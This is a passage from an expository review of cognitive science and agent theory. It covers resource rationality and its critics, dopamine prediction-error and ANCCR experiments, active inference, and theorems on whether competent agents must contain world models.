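Lieder and Griffiths cite perception as an area where people come close to the ideal under natural conditions. But in a large 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison described eight kinds of suboptimal perceptual decision, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, misjudged confidence, and giving the wrong weights to different sources of information. For instance, people who know that a faint signal will appear on most trials become readier to report it, but often less than they should. Rahnev and Denison advised researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and to build detailed models of how people make perceptual decisions, including suboptimal ones.

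Resource rationality can explain some of these failures as ways of saving effort, but others don't seem to save any. Evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly, yet people sometimes believe more strongly after seeing such evidence, especially when the belief is part of their identity. In 1956, Leon Festinger and colleagues documented a famous case of this in a cult whose members had predicted the date the world would end. Saving effort could explain why someone ignores contrary evidence, but not why the evidence would strengthen their belief.

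The critics' main complaint is that a defender can always suggest a further limit or goal that would make such behaviour optimal. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models "just-so stories", because modellers can choose the prior, the utilities and the description of the task after seeing the data. The sampling hypothesis has the same weakness as Ortega and Braun's formula, and it can be remedied in the same way, by requiring the number of samples that fits one question to fit others too. If each sample has a 0.9 chance of favouring the better answer, someone who takes three samples and goes with the majority should choose that answer about 97% of the time.

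In *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, Rahnev makes the related complaint that researchers who use resource rationality as a method for finding models can easily slip into claiming that people really are resource-rational.

### Learning from the deviations

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends optimality models on different grounds, arguing that their purpose is to expose where people depart from them. Fleig-Goldstein compares them to Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers assumed the theory was exact, calculated where the planets should be, and treated any discrepancy as a sign of something they had left out. Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They could then add Neptune to the calculations and look for smaller discrepancies.

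Fleig-Goldstein's main psychological example is learning categories, such as which insects sting. In 1990 John Anderson described an ideal learner who considers every way of grouping the insects seen so far and updates the probability of each grouping. Ten insects can be grouped in more than 100,000 ways, so no one could do this for long. Anderson assumed that people instead commit to the most probable grouping after each insect. Adam Sanborn and colleagues thought this choice of approximation was arbitrary and compared several approximations with the ideal learner and with people.

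People departed from the ideal in two systematic ways. Their conclusions depended on the order in which they saw the examples, and they chose groupings roughly in proportion to their probability, so about 10% of people would choose a grouping with a probability of 10%. Both departures fit a method called a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of groupings and, after each new example, draws their successors at random according to their probabilities. The filter came close to the ideal when it kept 100 groupings, but it matched people best when it kept only one. Order matters because a learner with a single grouping can't easily recover from a misleading early example.

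This result raised the question of why people would keep only one grouping. In simulations by Icard, an agent that kept ten groupings predicted only slightly better than one that kept a single grouping. Keeping a second grouping would be worthwhile only if the extra effort was worth less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. If people are making good use of their resources, the effort must be worth more than that. Researchers could test this estimate on other tasks, but Fleig-Goldstein notes that this has not yet been done.

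The argument answers part of the critics' charge. An optimality assumption can be useful even if it is false, provided that whatever researchers add to explain one deviation also improves their predictions elsewhere. Fleig-Goldstein grants that many different hidden limits could explain the same deviation. Such explanations can also be wrong. Astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet and the fault lay in Newton's theory. They could look for Neptune and Vulcan through a telescope. Psychologists need a comparable way to check claims about mental effort, such as measuring it independently of the choices they are trying to explain.

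The anchoring and planning experiments partly meet this demand, because the experimenters set some of the costs themselves. The prediction that people would search from the end of a path when the large values were there did not depend on any cost invented afterwards. Models of natural judgements are much more open to the criticism that their costs were invented afterwards, because nobody knows the cost of thinking in those cases.

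### Centaur, prediction without a theory

A program can also predict people's choices without assuming anything about what is optimal. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than models that psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well on tasks with a changed cover story or structure.

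Bowers and other critics replied that a model can predict people well without working as people do. When Bowers tested Centaur's short-term memory, it recalled 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, since a theory that leaves out the limits on human memory can't explain how those limits affect people's choices. The objection matters less if Centaur is used as a measuring instrument. If Centaur predicts a choice that a psychologist's model gets wrong, the psychologist learns that the choice was predictable and where to look for what the model lacks. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve an existing model of decision-making. Fleig-Goldstein's method needs a list of systematic deviations, and a good predictor can help supply one.

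### Ideals that the experiments cannot separate

The experiments are fairly strong evidence against two simple accounts of how people think. If people were exact Bayesian reasoners who always chose the best answer, they would not give each answer in proportion to its probability, and the category study makes it hard to dismiss this variation as random error. People also changed how they searched when the large values moved to the other end of the path, which they would not have done if they relied on one fixed heuristic.

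It is much harder to distinguish bounded optimality from the looser idea that people know several decent methods and learn which one works best. Both predict larger adjustments when errors are penalised more heavily, and a search from the far end of the path when the prizes are there. They differ over why people's behaviour departed slightly from the optimal model. For example, players gave too little weight to how far the best path was ahead of the others. A defender of bounded optimality will look for a further limit that explains this, while a defender of the looser view will conclude that people use a method that is merely good enough.

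Several of the other ideals make the same predictions in these tasks. The experimenters told participants the probabilities or gave them representative examples. When the probabilities are known, an infra-Bayesian's credal set contains only one distribution, so planning for the worst case is the same as maximising expected utility. A learner with low regret would also make nearly the same choices after enough practice. Ellsberg's urn does distinguish the Bayesian from the infra-Bayesian, because the proportion of black balls is unknown. Experimenters would need a task in which each person wants conflicting things to test the idea that a mind is a coalition, but everyone in the bus and spider experiments was collecting points.

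## What the brain's learning systems appear to compute

Choices in the bus and spider tasks fit several ideals equally well, but neuroscientists can also record from a brain while it learns. Their best evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that small groups of cells in the midbrain release into much of the forebrain. On the leading view, dopamine signals errors in the brain's predictions of reward. That would make the brain a reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards what to do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds an account of where the rewards come from. The neuroscientist Karl Friston denies that the brain's objective is to maximise reward, and proposes that it acts to make its expectations come true.

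### The temporal-difference error

AIXI compares actions by adding up rewards over every possible future. A cheaper method keeps one number for each situation, its value V, which estimates the total reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced psychologists to temporal-difference learning, which improves these estimates at every step. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give its error as

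δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t),

which is the reward now, plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the present one. The learner then moves V(t) by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 10 follows one step later. Let γ be 0.9, and let the learner correct half of each error. On the first trial the juice is unexpected, so the error is 10 and the learner raises the value of that moment to 5. On the second trial the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the light's value rises to 2.25. The prediction spreads backwards in this way, and the learner can correct the light's value without waiting for the juice. After many trials the moment of the juice is worth 10 and the light is worth 9.

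| Event | Reward | Discounted next value | Current value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before any learning | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Juice arrives, after learning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive, after learning | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys show the same pattern. The monkeys earned juice by touching a lever when a small light appeared. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the cells fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired below their normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

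The theory also explains an older finding about rats. If a light already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because there is no prediction error to learn from. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the dopamine hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though a somewhat controversial one.

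Temporal-difference learning approximates an ideal in that its estimates converge to the true expected values under certain conditions. The method assumes that the present cues contain everything relevant to what happens next, which an embedded agent can rarely count on.

### A range of predictions

In the classic theory, every dopamine cell measures rewards against the same prediction, the average. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested a newer idea from AI research, in which some cells use higher predictions than others. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A learner that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on a prediction of 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 7.5, where 3 × (10 − 7.5) balances 1 × (7.5 − 0). With the opposite weights, it settles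 on 2.5. Many such predictions together describe the spread of possible rewards.

Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. If all cells used the same prediction, they should switch from a dip to a burst at about the same amount. But when the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. A single mouse had cells of both kinds, so the differences were not just between mice. The cells that reacted more steeply to good surprises also tended to switch at larger amounts, as the theory predicts.

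An agent that stores only averages can't distinguish a certain 5 from a coin toss between 0 and 10, so it can't be cautious about risk. Storing the spread of outcomes could let a brain be cautious, but that doesn't show that brains use the spread for this purpose. Artificial learners perform better with a range of predictions partly because it helps them form better internal representations. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar range of optimism in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, with more optimistic cells towards the front.

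### Learning forwards or backwards

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival theory called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". The Transmitter describes its central idea as looking backward from a significant event, such as a reward, to see what came before it. The direction matters because the forward and backward probabilities can be very different. Suppose 10 out of 100 tones are followed by a reward, and rewards never come without a tone. The forward probability, that a tone will be followed by a reward, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a reward was preceded by a tone, is 100%. An animal that stores the backward probability can use Bayes' rule to calculate the forward one, by multiplying by the ratio of rewards to tones (1 × 10/100 = 10%).

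Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the error-signal theory with an experiment on extra rewards. Mice learned that an odour predicted water 75% of the time. Some then received extra water without warning between trials, and their licking and dopamine responses to the odour declined. Others received the same extra water, but a new odour announced it. They licked as much as before in response to the first odour, and their dopamine response to it declined less. The simplest forward and backward measures of how strongly the first odour is linked to water are the same for both groups, so neither explains the difference.

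The temporal-difference error can explain this result. Suppose the odour is worth 7.5. If waiting between trials is worth nothing, the odour raises the value by 7.5, but if unannounced water makes waiting worth 3, the odour raises it by only 4.5. When the water is announced, the mouse has less reason to expect it while smelling nothing, so waiting is worth less. But this explanation depends on how the mouse divides up the time between trials. A version of the model with perfect timing predicted a decline in both groups. Being able to choose the division makes the theory harder to refute, although Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks that learned a suitable division on their own.

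The timing of rewards is a bigger problem for the standard theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar water and waited either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice took an average of 94 trials to learn with the short wait and 8.8 with the long one. Total training time was therefore about the same, and the short-wait group apparently learned nothing extra from its additional trials. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the short wait and 3.6 with the long one. A temporal-difference learner could match these results if its learning rate grew in proportion to the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't explain why it should, whereas ANCCR does because it learns when rewards arrive.

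*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested the backward-looking idea by trying to make mice forget. Sugar water followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. The experimenters then withheld the sugar water after tone A until the mice no longer licked when they heard it.

- One group heard only tone A in this phase, and never got sugar. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory.
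- A second group also heard tone B, still followed by sugar half the time. They relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine cells just after the sugar arrived, mice in this condition kept the memory.
- A third group heard tone A alone for five days and tone B with sugar only in later sessions. They too were slow to relearn tone A.

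ANCCR correctly predicted that rewards without tone A would erase the memory, even days later. The usual explanation for fast relearning is that animals treat the period without rewards as a separate context and keep the old memory for the original one. This explanation wrongly predicts that the third group would relearn as quickly as the first, because both groups lost the habit under identical conditions.

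These results are good evidence that rewards trigger some backward-looking learning, but they don't rule out that dopamine cells compute a temporal-difference error, and other work suggests that they do. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and influences the cells that release it. In mice with no training on the task, dopamine rose when the stimulation began, stayed slightly below baseline while it was steady, and fell when it ended. A pure measure of change would have returned to baseline during steady stimulation, whereas the temporal-difference error stays below it whenever γ is less than 1.

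Campbell and colleagues estimated the discount factor γ at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward four seconds away worth about 8% of an immediate one. Another group's estimate of about 0.9 would make it worth about 66%. Both estimates imply discounting too steep for this circuit alone to explain why people save for retirement.

Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, does not think the finding rules it out, because ANCCR also involves calculating a difference in value (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

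Dopamine also does more than drive learning. When a cue signals food, some rats approach the cue and others go to where the food will arrive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* points out that the dopamine response moves to the cue only in the rats that approach it, although both groups have learned what the cue means. This fits the theory that dopamine makes a cue attractive. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the error signal both trains predictions and directly invigorates behaviour. Even after mice had finished learning, they licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to the cue. The dopamine signal looks much like a temporal-difference error, but how the rest of the brain uses it is far less settled.

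### A learner steered by older circuits

Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. Byrnes's 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Genes build its learning algorithms, but it starts life with no useful knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and contains hard-wired circuits for things like hunger, pain and social drives.

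The cortex also does the planning. In Byrnes's model, it generates a thought, such as going to the kitchen. The steering subsystem has no concept of a kitchen, so other learned circuits predict what the thought would lead to in terms it can use, such as food or pain. The steering subsystem then strengthens or suppresses the thought.

The model draws on an older hypothesis that the cortex is a general-purpose learner. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, and suggested that every area runs the same basic algorithm on different inputs. Mriganka Sur and colleagues later rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. In people blind from birth, visual cortex becomes active when they read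 Braille.

This is strong evidence that experience shapes what a patch of cortex does, but weaker evidence for a single algorithm. The ferrets' rewired cortex was less orderly than normal visual cortex, and cortical areas differ in their layers and cell types. A general-purpose learner acquires whatever habits its rewards favour, and these only sometimes include careful reasoning. This answers the objection that such a learner should not have to be taught logic.

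If Byrnes is right, the nearest ideal for a brain is a planner driven by reward, but its goals are not a fixed utility function. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, for example, rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. The rats at once began to approach the lever, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

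Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain how a brain could do this by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and weighting the values by current needs. Suppose a stream is worth 6 in water and 1 in food, and a berry bush is worth 1 in water and 8 in food. With weights of 1 for water and 0.2 for food, a thirsty animal values the stream at 6.2 and the bush at 2.6. If the animal becomes hungry instead and the weights swap, the stream's value becomes 2.2 and the bush's 8.2, without any relearning. The model predicts that individual dopamine cells specialise to some extent in particular kinds of reward.

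Changing appetites alone don't rule out a utility function, because the outcomes could include how hungry the animal was. A more serious difference from AIXI is that the planner judges a plan by how appealing it seems now. AIXI would take an addictive drug if it predicted enough reward. A person may predict the same pleasure and refuse because the thought of becoming addicted repels them. People's goals depend on the concepts they have learned and what they associate with those concepts, and both keep changing.

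### Active inference

Jan Kulveit described to Filan a similar guess about evolution, in which simple animals already had control circuits for food, mating and safety, and evolution later connected a general learner to them. DNA holds too little information to specify a career, but probably enough to specify a need for food. In Kulveit's version, however, the learner predicts sensory input instead of maximising reward. Active inference starts from this idea.

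The theory's central quantity is variational free energy. Let q(s) be the agent's credence in each possible state s of the world, and p(o, s) the probability its model gives to that state together with the observation o. Then

F = Σ q(s) log[q(s) / p(o, s)].

F is never less than the surprisal of the observation, −log p(o), and equals it only when q is the credence that Bayes' rule gives. In the bread distributor's case, a forecast of rain raised the credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63. Using natural logarithms, F is 1.19 if the distributor ignores the forecast, 1.00 at a credence of 0.5, and 0.97, its minimum, at 0.63. A brain that gradually lowers F therefore approximates Bayes' rule without applying it directly. The approximation may still be poor, because finding the minimum can be as intractable as any other form of inference.

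Agents can also reduce surprise by acting. If someone expects to be holding a cup and isn't, they can change the expectation or pick up the cup. In the theory, the brain infers how the muscles would have to move for the expectation to be true, and the muscles make that movement. Preferences are expectations of this kind. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the logarithms of the probabilities an agent assigns in advance to the observations it wants.

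To choose between plans, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, divide it into two terms:

G(plan) = Σ p(s | plan) log[p(s | plan) / p*(s)] + Σ p(s | plan) H(o | s).

The first, risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred distribution p*. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty H about what the agent would observe in each state. The agent is more likely to choose plans with lower scores.

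Suppose a walker's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to getting home and 0.1 to getting lost. On a lit road they can always tell where they are, but on an unlit path what they see is as random as a coin toss wherever they are.

| Route | Chance of getting home | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit path | 90% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lit road | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
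| Lit road with a guide | 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The walker avoids the unlit path because it is uninformative, so the theory gives agents a reason to explore without a separate rule for curiosity. But the walker also prefers an 80% chance of getting home to a certainty, because the theory counts the certainty as further from the preferred 90%. Ngo's runner, whose credence in training depends on an arbitrary target for winning, has much the same problem. A preferred probability of 0.999 would fix it here. Lower scores are better, and the guide would then score 0.001, while the lit road without a guide would score 0.88.

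Wilson and colleagues say that active inference includes expected utility maximisation, with log probabilities as the utilities. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but it can change the choice in active inference because the strength of a preference determines how much it counts relative to the other terms.

### The dark room

Critics asked why an agent that minimises surprise wouldn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and others reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. If an animal's model gives a 99% probability to eating each day, a day without food has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, even in a quiet room. The animal is also uncertain about what is in a room it has not explored.

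The reply works only if some expectations stay fixed whatever the evidence. An ordinary learner that went hungry for long enough would come to expect hunger and stop being surprised by it. Kulveit accepts that, by default, such a system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The standard solution is to add "fixed priors", such as an expectation of normal body temperature that no amount of cold can revise. This answers the objection, but the fixed priors serve the same function as Byrnes's hard-wired drives, and the principle of minimising surprise does not determine what those priors are.

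A second complaint is that the wider theory, Friston's free energy principle, fits anything that persists. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) write that any system that stays within its characteristic states can be described as if it were inferring the causes of its observations. They call this "somewhat tautological", though useful for building models, and note that nobody has yet established such a description for some open systems. Da Costa and colleagues add that any reinforcement learner satisfying their assumptions behaves like some active inference agent with suitable expectations. The principle is therefore a general way to describe agents, much like a utility function over whole histories, and observing behaviour alone could not refute it. Experiments can test only particular models that use it.

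### Measurements that could separate the theories

One such test uses information the animal can't act on. If dopamine tracks only expected reward, an early hint about a reward the animal can't change should have little value. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys preferred a cue that revealed how much water they would get over one that didn't, although the average amount was the same. Their dopamine cells also responded more strongly to the cue that signaled information. Active inference predicts a preference for information, but a reinforcement learner would behave the same way if evolution had made information rewarding.

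Reinforcement learners usually treat punishment as negative reward, whereas Friston and colleagues treat it as a constraint that rules out some states altogether. Burke and colleagues found that their spacing rule also holds for electric shocks, since mice with three times as long between shocks learned to fear the cue in a third as many trials. This suggests that learning about rewards and punishments follows at least one common rule, but it doesn't show how the brain uses the two when it plans.

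Researchers have also begun to look for prediction errors outside the dopamine system. In *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, Makino and Suhaimi (2025) found cells across the mouse cortex whose activity reflected reward prediction errors added up over different lengths of time, as their reinforcement-learning models predicted. Many active inference theorists expect the cortex to carry errors in predicting sensations. It could carry both kinds, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

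The stimulation experiment by Campbell and colleagues is a more demanding test than any of these. The temporal-difference equation predicted in advance how dopamine should respond to each of seven stimulation patterns, including the small drop during a steady signal. Active inference may be able to accommodate the result, but testing it as strictly would require an equally exact prediction about a particular circuit.

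## Whether competent agents must contain a world model

A reinforcement learner can act well by storing only a value for each action in each situation, with no record of what its actions lead to. AIXI and active inference agents predict the consequences of their plans before they choose. Neuroscientists can try to measure which kind of agent a brain resembles more. But if behaving competently enough requires a model of the world, a brain's behavior alone could show that it has one, which would answer part of the question.

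### The agent structure problem

In agent foundations, Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The idea has many precedents in earlier research, according to the online history *Agent structure problem*. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, described the theorem that would answer the question by showing that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. A virus can make people on every continent cough without planning anything, but it does not do so robustly, because it stops succeeding once they become immune.

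*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) adds a third part, a representation of the agent's values. The planner proposes actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the values determine which outcome is best. This is close to expected utility maximisation, but Altair also wants to include looser structures that perform well. Aronowitz's hungry diner shows that there are other ways to divide an agent into parts.

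### Lookup tables

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table. For any policy that acts well, someone could in principle list every sequence of observations it might receive, along with the action it would take next. A machine that only looked up its actions in this list would behave identically, with no model, planner or values inside it.

The list would need a row for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is one of two possibilities, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of 100 observations. Altair therefore suggests considering only programs below some maximum length. A short program that matches the list must exploit some pattern in it, and the hope is that this pattern amounts to agent structure. The limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program can't do very much.

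Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how long a program must be to contain a lookup table. Suppose a 10,000-bit program is tested on inputs whose correct outputs all differ from each other and from the inputs. A table of 502 inputs and their outputs takes up 1,004 × log₂ 1,004 bits, or about 10,011, even with the best possible compression, so if the program passes 502 tests, it isn't a lookup table.

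One commenter objected that most real programs mix calculation with table lookup. To square the last digit of a number, a program might calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood replied that such a program still captures something about the function, unlike a table that lists every input. This is fair, but it also means we learn little about a program by ruling out a pure table.

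Altair also suggests testing policies in more and more environments, because a finite table eventually runs out of rows. Cross (2026) proved a related theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. Suppose an environment grows one room at a time, and an agent can get out of any room by going left and then right. A policy that always goes left never gets out. A table with instructions for the first 1,000 rooms, and "go left" for everything else, gets out of only 1,000 rooms even when there are a million. A policy that alternates between left and right gets out of every room.

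Cross proves that, in the long run, a table's total score can't grow faster than the score of its default action. A policy whose score grows faster than that of every fixed action is therefore not a table, and must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Cross's policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the history and the goal one symbol at a time. Such a machine can handle infinitely many inputs only by repeating states, so its diagram must contain loops that lead to at least two different actions. The proof infers structure from behaviour, but only a little. The alternating policy also has such loops, and as far as anyone can tell it has no model, planner or values. Cross calls the result a starting point.

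### The good regulator theorem

A much older result, from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), seems stronger. It concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured unpredictability by entropy, the average surprisal of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is certain.

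To prove this, suppose that the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another when the system is in a given state, and that the outcomes differ. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it was not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always takes just one of them. Its action is then a function of the system's state.

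Conant and Ashby called this function a model, and concluded that a brain which regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. But a function from states to actions is much less than a model. A heater that runs on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and not at all in hot weather satisfies their definition, although it can't predict anything. A heater that is always off also satisfies it in a building that stays at a steady temperature by itself. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's whole state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics.

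Wentworth's repaired theorem concerns a regulator that receives some information, stores a summary of it, and learns only later which decision it faces. For example, the forecast raised the bread distributor's credence in rain to 0.63. If the only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, the distributor can forget the number and remember "take it". But the distributor has to remember the 0.63 if a rain ticket may be offered at any price up to $1, because any two different credences lead to different decisions at some price between them. Wentworth proves that if the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows optimal choices is equivalent to the Bayesian credences about the system's state.

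Unlike the original theorem, this one describes something inside the regulator. It also gives a plausible reason for a bounded agent to have beliefs, which is that it doesn't yet know what it will need them for. Its weakness is that it assumes the summary is as small as possible. Brains have reasons to save memory, but nobody has shown that they store the minimum. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) more modestly extends the original result to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

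### Bits of control and bits of information

Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller has to observe. Their theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I,

where ΔH is the number of bits by which the controller reduces the system's entropy, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without observing the system. I is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's action, meaning the number of bits that one gives about the other.

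Suppose eight coins lie on a table, each equally likely to show heads or tails, so that their entropy is eight bits. The controller can turn over any of the coins. If it does so without looking, they stay as random as before. If it looks at three of them, it can make those three show heads, which removes three bits, and by the theorem no other use of the same information would remove more. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call a controller optimal when it gains one bit of control from each bit of information, as this one does. But if the controller had a button that set every coin to heads, it would need no information.

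The information here is about which way up the coins are, not how coins behave. The theorem therefore shows that good control can require observation, but does not show that good control requires a world model.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) proves that a reward-maximising policy contains n log₂ m bits of information about how its environment works, where the environment has n states and m actions in each. This is the number of bits needed to specify one action for every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of how such an environment changes may need 1,900 separate probabilities. So an agent's policy can be optimal for one goal while containing only a little information about its world.

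### General agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at many goals must know far more. The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error.

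A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The definition doesn't require coherent preferences or any particular inner workings.

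The proof shows how to work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a worn switch starts a machine 70% of the time. We offer the agent two tasks. In both, it tries the switch ten times and turns the machine off after every success. The agent completes the "low" task if the machine starts at most r times, and the "high" task if it starts more than r times. It must commit to one task with its first action. We repeat the offer with different values of r.

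| r | Chance of completing the low task | Chance of completing the high task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal agent changes from the high task to the low one when r reaches 7. It would change at that point only if the switch worked between about 65% and 74% of the time, so an observer who has never seen the switch can infer this range from the agent's choices. With 100 tries instead of ten, the range narrows to 69.4%–70.4%.

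A less competent agent may change over at a slightly different point. If δ is 0.5, it can afford the wrong choice when r is 6 or 7, because the worse task is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can't afford the wrong choice when r is 5 or 8. In general, the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7, this gives the following limits.

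| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must therefore have an accurate model implicit in its choices, if it achieves that rate on deep enough goals. For a highly competent agent with deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The model can be inaccurate about rare events. If an event happens one time in 1,000, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.2 allow an error of 0.005, five times the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned about it.

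The theorem does not apply to an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. Suppose a button also starts the machine, but only 20% of the time. An agent that wants the machine running after its next action should use the switch, and it would make the same choice whether the switch worked 30% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for such goals put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. Deeper goals reveal more because the number of successes in many attempts depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

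The procedure in effect has the agent bet on frequencies, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction infers utilities from choices between gambles. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only about n of these goals. But an animal that is good at finding food and shelter may not be good at choosing between the high and low tasks, and if it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the assumption could be relaxed to competence on average, at least in a very small world. They trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

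### From the theorem to brains

The theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment, which no embedded agent does, so it does not show that human brains must contain world models, even though people pursue a huge range of goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. Wentworth had already said that a solution to the agent structure problem can't assume there is no hidden state, because it has to be able to represent the everyday world.

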